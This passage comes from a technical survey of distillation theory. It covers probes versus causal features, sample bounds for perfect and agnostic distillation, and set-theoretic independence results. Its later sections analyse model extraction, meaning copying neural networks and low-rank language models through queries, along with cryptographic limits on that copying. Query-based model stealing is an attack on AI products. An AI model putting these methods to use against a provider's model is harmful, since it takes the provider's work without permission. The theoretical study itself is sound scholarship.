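Even if the direction is unrelated to the feature, their sample covariance will be about σ/√n by chance when the feature has variance 1. Without a penalty, the probe's coefficient for that direction is then about 1/(σ√n), which is larger when the activations vary less. With n = 8,000, the coefficient is about 0.01 when σ = 1 and about 11 when σ = 0.001. The probe therefore puts most of its weight on directions along which the activations barely vary.

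Some of the first probe's apparent accuracy is overfitting. It had 4,096 coefficients and was tested on the same 8,000 prompts used to fit it, so it would have seemed to explain about half the variance of pure noise. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer where they could use every possible input up to a certain length, which leaves no sampling noise.

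A penalty on the coefficients has much the same effect as Boix-Adserà's limit τ. He needs the limit to bound how many clauses can pass, and these results suggest it also steers probes towards features the network uses. But too strong a penalty made the interventions less accurate again, so a tighter limit is not always better.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a probe that detects true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. About 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among the features that most affected the model's behaviour. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that were only aligned with the probe and 1% for random ones.

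*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the final count, though probes could barely recover the count from them. In the last layer, probes recovered it easily, but changing those activations had no effect. So when a linear probe rejects a clause, the network may still be using it in some other form.

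Since the tree theorem requires only encoding, these findings limit what an extracted tree explains, not how accurate it is.

### The right answers without the right features

Two networks can give nearly the same answers while only one has linear features. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) showed this with distillation. They trained a network to recognise 33 classes of birds and also to encode attributes such as crest colour linearly. They then distilled it into students of the same architecture. Students trained in the usual way, to match the teacher's output probabilities, classified the birds well, but linear probes on these students identified the attributes only slightly more often than chance (about 3%). When the students instead matched the teacher's raw scores, before the conversion to probabilities, the probes were far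 more accurate, and for one version their accuracy came within 17 percentage points of that on the teacher.

The usual training objective puts little weight on very unlikely answers, so a student can change the scores of those answers a lot with little effect on the objective. Nielsen and colleagues proved that matching probabilities limits the difference in raw scores if no probability is too small, but the guarantee is weak. If the smallest probability is one in a million, their bound on the squared difference in scores is about 760 million times the mismatch in probabilities.

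This is a problem for chains of distillation, such as compressing a large network into a small one and then extracting a tree from the small one. The first step can preserve nearly all of the large network's answers and still destroy the linear features that the second step relies on.

### Structured copies of real networks

Other experiments distil parts of real models without first checking for linear features. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* distilled one middle layer from each of three small language models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-270M and Pythia-410M, into a mixture of experts, a layer with many small parts of which only a few are active on any input. The students had up to 100,000 experts of one neuron each, and learned from about four million activations produced by Wikipedia text. In some cases with the two larger models, they matched the original layer as well as an ordinary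 student with eight times as many active neurons.

This advantage nearly disappeared when random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replaced the real activations. The hidden structure therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. The tree algorithm probes networks on uniformly random inputs, so it could miss structure that appears only on real ones. The experiment is a much weaker test of readability, since nobody could follow a layer with 100,000 experts.

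People do extract trees from networks trained on more realistic tasks, but these trees are large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distilled networks that control groups of communicating agents. It used an ordinary greedy tree-growing program and 100,000 situations recorded over 1,000 runs. Each agent's tree had about 1,800 tests with a depth limit of 15 and about 4,200 with a limit of 20. Smaller trees might do as well, because greedy programs don't find the smallest. But at depth 20 the factor 2ʳ in the theorem is about a million, and the theorem doesn't remove it because the inputs are not uniform.

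### How much the tree depends on the sample

A tree can match a network closely even if chance determined some of the tree's tests. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that what people learn from an extracted tree may depend more on the particular inputs used to build it than on the network. The paper makes an exception for a tree that replaces the network, because that tree does explain the predictions people receive.

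Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, worked out how many inputs it takes to make the choice of tree repeatable. They hold the network fixed, generate many candidate trees, and treat two trees as the same if they test the same variables in the same places. Suppose that the best tree beats a rival by Δ in its rate of disagreement with the network, and that the difference between their errors on a single input has variance σ². The chance that a fresh sample would reverse the order falls below 5% once

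n > 2 · 1.645² · σ² / Δ²

For example, if two trees disagree with the network on 5% and 6% of inputs, and never on the same ones, this takes about 6,000 inputs. If the rates are 5% and 5.1%, it takes about 550,000. With many competing trees, it takes more inputs because the total chance of a reversal has to stay below the limit. Zhou and colleagues set a maximum sample size because the procedure can otherwise run for a very long time when trees have nearly equal disagreement rates.

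Two different trees can both be exactly right. For example, a tree that checks whether x₁ and x₂ differ can test either variable first. We can't tell which version is closer to how the network works from more data or from Boix-Adserà's accuracy figures.

### Tests that are still missing

Boix-Adserà's experiments and Le and Weber's both used uniformly random inputs to train the networks, probe them and score the results. They therefore did not test the most demanding part of the assumption, that a network trained on other data still encodes the clauses on uniform inputs. Training networks on the same random trees but with correlated inputs would test this directly. Boix-Adserà leaves experiments beyond synthetic data to future work.

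There is also little evidence about networks that only approximate a tree, and most networks trained on natural data would at best do that. Extraction failed on Le and Weber's networks at depths 4 and 5, which made many mistakes, but it also failed on their perfect network at depth 2, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect the mistakes had.

Some true clauses in Boix-Adserà's experiment might rank highly even if the network doesn't encode them separately. Clauses near the root of a random tree are often correlated with the network's answer, and activations near the output are bound to reflect that answer. A further test could rank the same clauses by their correlation with the answers alone, which would show how many of the trees required access to the network's representations.

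## How many samples distillation needs

Every sample count so far is for a particular algorithm. Boix-Adserà's tree algorithm, for instance, uses samples from D to compare candidate trees. Another algorithm might need fewer, so we now ask how many samples distillation requires when computing time is unlimited. With unlimited time, an algorithm can work out everything about the function a model computes, so the way the model is written doesn't matter and we can treat F and G as sets of functions.

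Boix-Adserà found that the number of samples distillation needs depends almost entirely on whether the target class G can match the source arbitrarily closely. A few hundred samples are plenty if it can, but otherwise distillation may need as many samples as learning.

### Perfect distillation

A class F is *perfectly distillable* into G if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some algorithm (ε, δ)-distils F into G. The number of samples may depend on ε and δ, but G stays the same.

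When the input space X is finite, perfect distillation needs no samples. Suppose D is uniform over X, the error must be at most 1/(2|X|), and δ = ½. The algorithm succeeds at least half the time, so for each f, some g in G must have an error this small. A single disagreement between f and g would give an error of 1/|X|, so g equals f everywhere. Therefore f itself belongs to G, and the algorithm can return it without drawing any samples.

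Countable input spaces, such as the set of all strings, take slightly more work. Choose finite sets X₁ ⊆ X₂ ⊆ … that together contain every input. For strings, Xₘ could be all strings of length at most m. By the argument above, with D uniform over Xₘ, some gₘ in G agrees with f on all of Xₘ. The algorithm is then:

1. Draw n samples from D.
2. Find the smallest m for which Xₘ contains all of them.
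3. Return gₘ.

Since gₘ can be wrong only outside Xₘ, the algorithm fails only if more than a fraction ε of the probability lies outside. Let X_M be the largest of the sets that leave out more than ε. A failure means that all n samples landed in X_M, and the probability of this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). It is at most δ once

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln 20 is about 3.00, so 300 samples are enough, whatever F and G are.

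Some pairs of classes need this many samples. Let the inputs be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, let the source always output 0, and let G contain the thresholds gᵢ, where gᵢ(x) = 1 if x > i and 0 otherwise. No threshold equals the source, but gᵢ matches it on every input up to i, so the algorithm returns gᵢ, where i is the largest number in its sample.

Now suppose that some algorithm draws n samples and all of them are 1. It returns some gᵢ, perhaps choosing i at random, and we can find a number M so large that i almost certainly does not exceed it. Let D put slightly more than ε of its probability on M + 1 and the rest on 1. With probability close to (1 − ε)ⁿ, the algorithm sees only 1s, returns a threshold at M or below, and has an error above ε. So (1 − ε)ⁿ can't exceed δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires 299 samples, and 299 are also enough, because the formula rounds up slightly.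 (The printed proof adds a term δ/2 that it should subtract, and places the rare point one step too close. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion.)

### How much the small numbers show

These numbers are far below what learning usually requires. Boix-Adserà sees this as support for a division of labour in which a large company trains a model on a huge amount of data and smaller groups distil it with far fewer resources.

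On a finite input space, though, "perfectly distillable" means that G contains F. Fixed-length inputs in a digital computer always form a finite space, so this covers all the trees and juntas over d binary variables in the earlier sections. By the formula in the background section, a learner needs up to about 74,500 examples to find a 10-junta among 100 variables. A distiller needs none, because it already has the function. It still has to translate the function into a model in G, which takes computing time instead of samples and can be NP-hard, as it is for the networks built from vertex cover.

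The countable case adds less than it seems to. Every function on strings is perfectly distillable into finite automata of any size, even if no automaton computes it, because for any finite set of strings some automaton matches the function on all of them. The algorithm draws 300 strings, finds the longest, and returns an automaton that stores the function's value on every string up to that length. If the longest string has 20 bits, the automaton is a lookup table with about two million entries.

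A limit on the automaton's size prevents this. Only finitely many automata have at most N states, so if for every m some automaton of that size matches f on Xₘ, then one of them matches f on Xₘ for infinitely many m, and therefore everywhere. Then f already belongs to G, and the algorithm again needs no samples. So the 300 samples are needed only when G is infinite, and then nothing limits the size of the output. Boix-Adserà notes that his result also doesn't cover target classes that grow as ε shrinks, for example when a more accurate copy requires a larger circuit.

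Many useful cases of distillation aren't perfect in this sense. The network that computes the OR of 1,000 medical tests matches a panel of five tests on its own patients but not on every possible input. An algorithm that knows the network can look for a panel that makes no mistakes on a sample of patients. There are 8.25 × 10¹² panels of five tests, so by the formula for finite classes, it needs at most

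(ln(8.25 × 10¹²) + ln 20) / 0.01 ≈ 3,274

patients for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A learner without the network has the same bound. Here the network saves labels rather than samples, because it can say which patients are ill. That may still be a large saving, since unlabelled data are often much cheaper than labelled data.

### When no target matches the source

If no member of G matches the source even on the data, the task is agnostic distillation, and the algorithm has to find out which mistakes are rarest. *Learning a Classifier When the Labeling Is Known* (Ben-David and Ben-David, 2011) studies this problem when F is the set of all functions on X. The learner knows the correct label of every input, receives unlabelled samples from an unknown D, and must return a member of G whose error is close to the lowest possible.

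They proved that for every learnable target class, the number of samples grows in one of three ways as ε shrinks, and that a simple combinatorial property of the class determines which:

| Samples needed | Example of a target class | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all functions on a finite set | returns the source |
| order 1/ε | functions on the whole numbers that answer 1 only finitely often | copies the source up to the largest number in the sample and answers 0 beyond it |
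| at least order 1/ε² | decision trees with a single test | compares error rates |

No class falls in between, at ε^(−3/2) for example.

The choice in the second section between "answer x₂" and "answer x₃" as one-test copies of the small tree belongs in the last row. Suppose x₁ = 1 on 51% of inputs, and x₂ and x₃ are fair coin tosses. The two trees then have errors of 25.5% and 24.5%. An algorithm that counts mistakes needs about 13,500 samples to choose the better tree with 95% confidence, compared with 300 for perfect distillation at the same ε and δ. Distilling into trees with a size limit usually involves comparisons like this, because the algorithm has to choose among several imperfect trees.

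The 1/ε² lower bound also applies to ordinary learning from noiseless labels, since a learner in that setting knows less than one who has every label in advance. *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) shows that the VC dimension doesn't determine the number of examples needed in this setting. For any value of the VC dimension, some classes need only about VC/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while others need on the order of VC/ε². The paper also shows that an improper learner can learn some classes from about VC/ε examples even though every proper learner needs on the order of VC/ε².

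An example with two inputs, a and b, shows how the form of the output can matter this much. The correct label is 0 on both. G contains two functions, one that outputs 1 only on a and one that outputs 1 only on b. A proper learner must choose one of these, so it has to find out which input is rarer. If their probabilities are 50.5% and 49.5%, this takes about 27,000 samples at 95% confidence. An improper learner can memorise the labels it has seen, and after about 300 samples any input it has missed is almost certainly too rare to matter.

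Ben-David and colleagues also used memorising to obtain the sample size described in the background section, which grows as K^(1/3)/ε for classes of finite diameter K. Their learner picks the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, then replaces its output with the observed label on every input in the sample. The resulting function usually lies outside the class, so the bound doesn't carry over to distillation, where the output must belong to G.

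### A target class that needs as many samples as learning

Boix-Adserà extended the two-input example to show how bad agnostic distillation can get. Let X consist of m pairs of inputs, so that |X| = 2m, and let the source always output 0. G contains the 2ᵐ functions that output 1 on exactly one input in each pair. Every function in G is wrong on half of the inputs, and the algorithm has to choose which half.

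In each pair, D gives one input the probability (1 + α)/(2m) and the other (1 − α)/(2m). The best g makes all its mistakes on the rarer inputs. Each pair the algorithm gets wrong adds α/m to the error. As with the biased coin in the background section, deciding which input of a pair is rarer takes on the order of 1/α² samples from that pair. On average, one sample in m falls in a given pair, so the total is on the order of m/α².

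Boix-Adserà sets α = 70ε. He shows that an algorithm with at most

m / (20,000 ε²)

samples gets at least about 3% of the pairs wrong on average, for some choice of the rarer inputs. Its error then exceeds the best achievable by about 2.1ε or more on average. From this he derives that the excess is at least ε with probability at least 1/70, for any ε up to 1/100.

So the proof covers values of δ below 1/70. The published theorem allows δ up to ½, which is too high. With a single pair, an algorithm can draw one sample and return the function whose mistake is on the other input. That function is the best choice with probability at least ½ for any D, but at ε = 0.001 the theorem would require 50 samples. With many pairs, the share of wrong choices varies little from run to run, so a failure probability of ½ should be provable, but the printed argument doesn't prove it.

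Twenty binary variables give about a million inputs, and at ε = 0.01 the bound is about 262,000 samples. It is this small because of the constant 1/20,000. The bound scales with m and ε as it does in agnostic learning, which takes on the order of m/ε² examples because the VC dimension of G is m. Knowing the source therefore saves at most a constant factor here, even though the source is as simple as a function can be.

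The difficulty comes from requiring the output to belong to G. *Comparative Learning* (Hu and Peale, 2022) analyses a learner that is given examples labelled by a function from one known class and has to do as well as the best member of another class. The number of examples it needs depends on the *mutual VC dimension*, the size of the largest set that both classes shatter. This can be finite even when each class has an infinite VC dimension. In the paired example it is zero, because the source class contains only one function and can't shatter even one point. The learner may return a function outside the second class, so here it returns the constant 0 without using any data.

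### Discarding targets that can never be best

An upper bound for agnostic distillation should be small when the source lets the algorithm ignore most targets in G. Boix-Adserà's bound uses only the *error set* of each target, meaning the inputs on which the target disagrees with the source. If the error set of g contains the error set of h, then h is at least as good as g under every distribution, and the algorithm can ignore g. The remaining targets form the *Pareto frontier*.

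Let P be the VC dimension of the error sets on the frontier, for the source in F that makes it largest. (In an infinite class, error sets can keep shrinking without end. The definition then uses the smallest VC dimension of any subset of G that has, for every g in G, a member at least as good everywhere.) An algorithm that picks the remaining target with the fewest mistakes on the sample needs on the order of

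(P + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

samples.

This can be far below the bound for learning. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, the source always answers 0, and G contains every function that answers 1 on input 1, on input 2, or on both. If a function answers 1 on input 1, its other labels are unrestricted, so G shatters the remaining 999 inputs and has a VC dimension of 999. But every extra answer of 1 is another mistake, so the frontier contains only two targets, one wrong only on input 1 and the other wrong only on input 2. The frontier's VC dimension is 1, and the algorithm only has to compare how often the two inputs occur.

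For small decision trees, discarding may remove almost nothing. Suppose the network answers x₂ when x₁ = 0 and x₃ when x₁ = 1, and let G contain all trees with at most one test over 100 variables. These trees compute 202 functions: the two constants, the 100 variables and their negations. "Answer ¬x₂" is discarded because it is wrong whenever x₁ = 0 or x₂ = x₃, which includes every case where "answer x₃" is wrong. "Answer ¬x₃" is discarded because it similarly makes every mistake that "answer x₂" makes. The other 200 functions remain, including "answer x₇", because each is the best under some distribution. The VC dimension is 7 before and after. Ruling out "answer x₇" requires data or some prior knowledge of D.

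The bound can also be far too high. Even for the thresholds on the whole numbers, where P = 1, it grows as 1/ε², although order 1/ε is enough. Boix-Adserà also gives an example in which P is meant to be infinite although no samples are needed. As printed, the example doesn't work, because some of its error sets contain others, and once these are discarded the VC dimension is only 2. But the paired construction supplies a replacement. Let the source always answer 0, and let the inputs be the whole numbers together with a separate block of m pairs for every m. G contains two kinds of function:

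- for each whole number j, the function that answers 1 only on j;
- for each block, every function that answers 1 on exactly one input from each pair in that block and 0 everywhere else.

No error set contains another, so none of them can be discarded. The block with m pairs gives a VC dimension of at least m, and there are blocks of every size, so P is infinite. Yet an algorithm can ignore the blocks, pick j at random from 1 to 2,000, and return the function that is wrong only on j. Fewer than 100 inputs can have a probability above 1%, so the chance of picking one of them is below 5%. This meets the requirement for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 without any samples.

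The random choice matters because if the algorithm fixed j in advance, D could put all its probability on that j. A deterministic algorithm can instead return a j that doesn't appear in its sample, but it needs about 760 samples for the same guarantee.

### A sample size that the axioms of mathematics don't determine

The VC dimension determines, up to constant factors, how many examples agnostic learning needs. A 2017 result shows that no closely similar quantity can exist for agnostic distillation. Boix-Adserà credits Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin with pointing out the connection between that result and distillation.

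Each g in G has a set of inputs on which it agrees with the source. Agnostic distillation amounts to finding one of these sets whose probability is nearly as high as possible, given only samples from D. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) called this the expectation maximization problem, or EMX, in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, and noted that it was already implicit in the known-labeling model. Their later version of the paper, *Learnability can be undecidable*, illustrates the problem with a website choosing an advertisement. Each advertisement appeals to a certain set of people, such as sports fans, and the goal is to use a sample of past visitors to pick the one whose audience visits most often.

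The family that causes trouble contains all finite subsets of X. In terms of distillation, the source always answers 1, and each target answers 1 on a finite list of inputs and 0 on the rest. D is restricted to countably many inputs to avoid technical problems with measuring sets. Some finite list then always has probability above 1 − ε, and the task is to find one.

An algorithm can list all the whole numbers up to the largest in its sample, as in perfect distillation. This fails on the real numbers, because infinitely many reals lie below any given one. Whether another method works depends on whether two cooperating players, Alice and Bob, can win a game. Alice receives a finite set S and may send Bob at most k of its elements. Bob must then name a finite set that contains all of S. For whole numbers, k = 1 is enough, because Alice can send the largest element and Bob can name every whole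 number up to it.

The size of the whole numbers is called ℵ₀, the next larger size is ℵ₁, and so on. The smallest size above all of these is ℵ_ω. If X has size ℵ₁, we can order it so that only countably many elements come before any given one. Alice sends the last element of S in this order. The rest of S then lies in a countable set that Bob can number, and Alice also sends the highest-numbered of those elements, so two elements are enough. In general, Alice and Bob can win with k elements exactly when X is smaller than ℵ_k, so some fixed k works exactly when X is smaller than ℵ_ω.

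A winning strategy gives a distillation algorithm. The algorithm draws n samples, works out Bob's answer for every group of at most k samples, and returns the union of these answers. To bound its error, draw one extra sample and leave out one of the n + 1 at random. Bob's answer for some k of the n + 1 samples contains all the others, so the algorithm can miss the left-out sample only if it is one of those k. The expected error is therefore at most k/(n + 1). With k = 2 and n = 3,999, it is at most 0.0005, so the error exceeds 1% with probability at most 5%. Ben-David and colleagues also proved the converse, that any successful algorithm gives a winning strategy for some k.

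So the real line allows distillation into finite lists exactly when the number of reals is below ℵ_ω. The usual axioms of mathematics, ZFC, don't determine whether it is. If ZFC is consistent, then it is consistent with there being ℵ₁ reals, which is the continuum hypothesis, and also with there being more than ℵ_ω. The 3,999 samples above are enough if there are ℵ₁ reals, but if there are more than ℵ_ω, no finite number is enough, even for an error of ⅓ and a failure probability of ⅓.

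In *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, Taylor (2019) recommends the word "independent" for this rather than "undecidable", because "undecidable" usually describes questions that no computer program can answer in finite time. The result concerns whether any rule exists for turning samples into lists, including rules that no computer could follow.

The source can be matched as closely as one likes here, so the result also limits perfect distillation. The theorem with 300 samples covers countable input spaces. Whether a similar theorem holds for the real line can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). This undecidability has no direct effect on practice, since computers store real numbers with finite precision.

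### Which characterisations this rules out

Three inputs and eight functions are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least 3. No dimension with finite evidence of this kind can characterize which classes allow agnostic distillation, and proving this doesn't require an independence result. Distillation is impossible when the input space has size ℵ_ω, the source always answers 1, and the target class G consists of the finite lists. It becomes trivial if the constant 1 is added to G. Any finite collection of inputs and targets from the original class is also present in the larger one, so finite evidence that the original is hard would wrongly show that the larger one is hard too.

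Ben-David and colleagues ruled out a broader group of properties, those of *finite character*. Such a property can be written as a logical formula in which every "there exists" and every "for all" refers to an input in X or to a member of the class. Whether the constant 1 has been added is one example, because it can be written as "there exists a member that contains every input." The proof compares two mathematical universes that satisfy the axioms and contain the same real numbers and the same finite lists. A property of finite character has the same truth value in both, but distillation is possible in only one. So no such property can separate the classes that need few samples from those that need many, once both numbers exceed a certain constant.

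This conclusion needs more than independence. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) points out that moving to another universe can change the inputs or the class itself, and the dimension could change with them. The argument therefore needs two universes with the same inputs and the same class.

Other characterisations remain possible, using properties that refer to further objects, such as the strategies in the game with Alice and Bob. The size of the best strategy characterises EMX for families in which any two sets lie inside a third. For these families, Ben-David and colleagues also found that the number of samples grows only as 1/ε for a fixed δ, if the task is possible at all. In distillation, the condition means that for any two targets there is a third that is right wherever either of them is right. The paired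 functions violate this condition, because if two of them make opposite choices, the third target would have to make no mistakes.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a characterisation restricted to finite or countable input spaces, which are the ones that matter for computers. This pattern also appears in a related problem in the 2026 work, where a learner sees only inputs with the label 1 and must return a member of the class. The central example has a large set A and a list of extra inputs called markers. The class contains every set with a single input and every set made of A plus one marker. A learner whose samples all come from A can't return A, so it has to add a marker and risk a mistake there. A randomised learner spreads the risk by choosing the marker at random, much like the algorithm above that picks j from 1 to 2,000. A deterministic learner has to choose the marker based on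 the samples. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this works if A is no larger than the real line and fails if A is large enough. When A has size ℵ_ω, the axioms don't settle whether it works.

Yet on every input space of cardinality less than ℵ_ω, which includes all countable ones, they found three combinatorial conditions that determine exactly which classes a deterministic learner can learn. Earlier work had extended independence results to bandit problems and classification with many labels, among other problems. A natural next step would be to find comparable conditions for agnostic distillation on countable input spaces, which the 2017 theorem does not rule out.

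## What the theory says about copying a model through queries

The sample counts in the last section apply to an algorithm with full access to the source model. *Model extraction*, or model stealing, is distillation with query access only, which is what customers of a commercial model usually have. The copy can usually take any form, because its maker wants it to work and seldom needs to read it. Queries are enough to copy juntas and shallow trees, but neural networks and language models are much richer classes.

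### Copying behaviour without finding the weights

Someone who copies a model may want the same answers on inputs from D, or they may want the source's own weights. The weights are often impossible to recover, because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer, for example, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs.

Even when a weight does affect the output, the effect can be too small to find. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example with one input and three neurons. Each neuron applies the function σ(z) = max(0, z), known as a ReLU, and the network computes

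F(x) = σ(x − a) + σ(x − a − w) − σ(2x − 2a − w)

The output is 0 except between a and a + w, where it rises to w/2 and falls back to 0. If w is one millionth, finding a takes on the order of a million queries per unit of length searched. But someone who only wants to approximate the model's behaviour can return the constant 0, which has an average squared error below 10⁻¹⁹ on inputs from a standard normal distribution.

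Chen and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can copy the behaviour of any network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They measure the error as the average squared difference from the source on Gaussian inputs. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in d, the number of neurons, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and bounds on the weights and thresholds.

The algorithm uses the fact that the network's output along any straight line through the input space is made up of straight segments. The output bends where a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope at an isolated bend reveals that neuron's weights. Earlier methods used binary search to find the bends, and could recover every parameter only if the neurons' weight vectors were linearly independent and well separated. Binary search fails on the small bump above because the slope is zero at both ends of the search interval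 and, almost always, in the middle too.

Chen and colleagues showed that bends lie close together only when a group of neurons are nearly alike, and that a few neurons can replace such a group. The algorithm therefore collects representative neurons and fits their combination by linear regression. The copy behaves like the source but may have quite different weights. The number of queries must grow as a power of 1/ε, because a bump just large enough to matter can be anywhere. The binary search for juntas avoids this growth because the source is assumed to depend on only a few variables.

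No known polynomial-time algorithm learns all these networks from random examples. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, no such algorithm exists when the labels contain a little noise. Queries therefore seem to make the task much easier, though the comparison is not exact because the query algorithm receives noiseless answers.

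### Deeper networks can resist every query

Queries are no longer enough to copy a network when it can compute a *pseudorandom function*. This is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Each function is quick to compute with its key, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a table of random bits, even by evaluating it on inputs of the algorithm's choice.

Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs and its weights contain such a key. After a million queries, the chance that a random input has already been queried is about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. On inputs not yet queried, an efficient copy can do barely better than guessing, because good predictions would distinguish the function from coin tosses. Leslie Valiant noted this connection in 1984.

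Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to networks with real-valued inputs in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. Their network treats the sign of each input as a bit and computes the pseudorandom function of those bits. When an input is too close to zero for the network to read its sign reliably, the output shrinks towards 0. This conversion adds two hidden layers. No efficient algorithm can then copy every such network to within an average squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs, whatever queries it makes and whatever form the copy takes.

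The theorem holds if either of two cryptographic assumptions is true:

- *Decisional Diffie–Hellman.* In certain groups, someone who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ can't efficiently distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. This makes networks with six hidden layers hard to copy.
- *Learning with Errors (LWE).* Someone who sees many linear equations in unknown whole numbers, modulo q, each with a small error added, can't efficiently distinguish them from random equations. This makes networks hard to copy from some fixed number of layers on.

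The same work shows that two hidden layers are already hard to learn from noise-free random examples. That result assumes that a variant of LWE, in which rounding replaces the random errors, is hard. For Gaussian inputs, the known results are:

| Hidden layers | From random examples | From queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hard with slightly noisy labels, open without noise | polynomial time |
| 2 | hard | polynomial time under further conditions on the weights |
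| 3 to 5 | hard | open |
| 6 or more | hard | hard |

The gap in the last column may be hard to close. Chen and colleagues connect it to a long-standing open question about how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function.

The results of autumn 2026 leave the query lower bound in place. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of LWE in quasi-polynomial time, but only versions whose equations have extra algebraic structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices, the setting of plain LWE. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

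Diffie–Hellman is the weaker of the two assumptions, because a large quantum computer would break it. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to quantum-resistant cryptography. But the theorem needs only one of the assumptions to hold. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the theorem either, because the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial time.

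This lower bound rules out an efficient method that copies *every* deep network through queries. A guarantee for language models, which are deep networks, therefore has to assume something about their structure. The bound concerns networks built around a secret key, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

### Language models of low rank

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, assume that a limited amount of information about the beginning of a text determines how it may continue. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts of T symbols from an alphabet of A symbols. Splitting every text after t symbols gives a table with a row for each possible beginning (a *history*) and a column for each possible continuation (a *future*). Each entry is the probability of that future given that history. The model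 has rank at most R if, for every t, the table has R rows such that every other row is a weighted sum of them.

Hidden Markov models have this property. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at random, and each symbol it produces depends only on the current state. For example, suppose a machine holds two coins. Coin A lands on 1 with probability ¾ and coin B with probability ¼. The machine starts with a random coin, and after each toss it switches to the other coin with probability ¼. An observer sees only the results. For histories and futures of two tosses, the table is:

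| History | Chance that coin A is next | Future 11 | Future 10 | Future 01 | Future 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2/3 | 34.4% | 24.0% | 19.8% | 21.9% |
| 01 | 4/7 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 3/7 | 25.4% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 30.8% |
| 00 | 1/3 | 21.9% | 19.8% | 24.0% | 34.4% |

The history affects the future only through the chance that coin A is next, so two rows determine the rest. For instance, the row for 10 is 2/7 of the row for 11 plus 5/7 of the row for 00. With histories and futures of ten tosses, the table has more than a million entries, but its rank is still 2. In general, the table for a hidden Markov model with R states has rank at most R.

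The choice of basis affects how much errors grow. If the basis consists of the rows for 11 and 00, the other rows need only coefficients between 0 and 1. If it consists of the rows for 01 and 10, the row for 11 is 5/3 of the first minus 2/3 of the second, which magnifies any errors in those two rows. A *barycentric spanner* is a basis that gives every row with coefficients between −1 and 1. One always exists, because we can choose the basis rows that span the largest possible volume. If some other row had a coefficient larger than 1 in size, replacing the corresponding basis row with it would give a larger volume.

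### Copying a low-rank model

In Liu and Moitra's setting, the learner makes *conditional queries*. It chooses a history and receives one random future from the model, much as a customer sends a prompt and receives a completion. Random texts alone would probably not be enough, because hidden Markov models can encode noisy parities.

For each position in the text, the algorithm samples histories and picks up to R of them as an approximate spanner. The rows are too long to write down, so it estimates them only on a polynomial number of futures, drawn from the continuations of the sampled histories. To generate a text, the copy keeps coefficients that express the current history's row in terms of the spanner, and uses them to compute the probabilities of the next symbol. After drawing a symbol, it has to express the new row in terms of the spanner for the next position.

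Errors can compound in this change of basis, because the coefficients can grow by a constant factor at every symbol and any errors grow with them. Replacing the new row with the nearest one that has small coefficients can also double the error. The true row is unknown, so the replacement is chosen to be close to the new row, and if distance is measured by the sum of the absolute differences, it can be twice as far from the true row as the new row was. An error of one in a million that doubles at every symbol exceeds 1 after 20 symbols.

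Liu and Moitra avoid the doubling by measuring distance with relative entropy:

KL(z‖w) = Σᵢ zᵢ ln(zᵢ/wᵢ)

Let w be the estimated row and z* the closest point to it, by this measure, in a convex set. Then every z in the set satisfies

KL(z‖z*) ≤ KL(z‖w)

The true row lies, at least approximately, in the set of rows with small coefficients, so the replacement does not move the estimate away from it. Each symbol adds a small error but doesn't multiply the earlier ones, so the total error grows linearly in T rather than exponentially. However, the copy has to solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates.

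The resulting theorem covers every model of rank at most R. With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm outputs a model whose *total variation distance* from the source is at most η, meaning that the probabilities the two models assign to any set of texts differ by at most η. The number of conditional queries and the running time are polynomial in R, A, T and 1/η. The copy can then generate any number of texts without further queries.

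An earlier algorithm by Kakade and colleagues needed an additional condition, called high fidelity, that many low-rank models don't satisfy. Both that algorithm and Liu and Moitra's extend the idea behind Angluin's L*. L* needs a separate state for every distinct row of its table, while Liu and Moitra's algorithm needs only enough rows to span the others.

### Probabilities and logits in real language models

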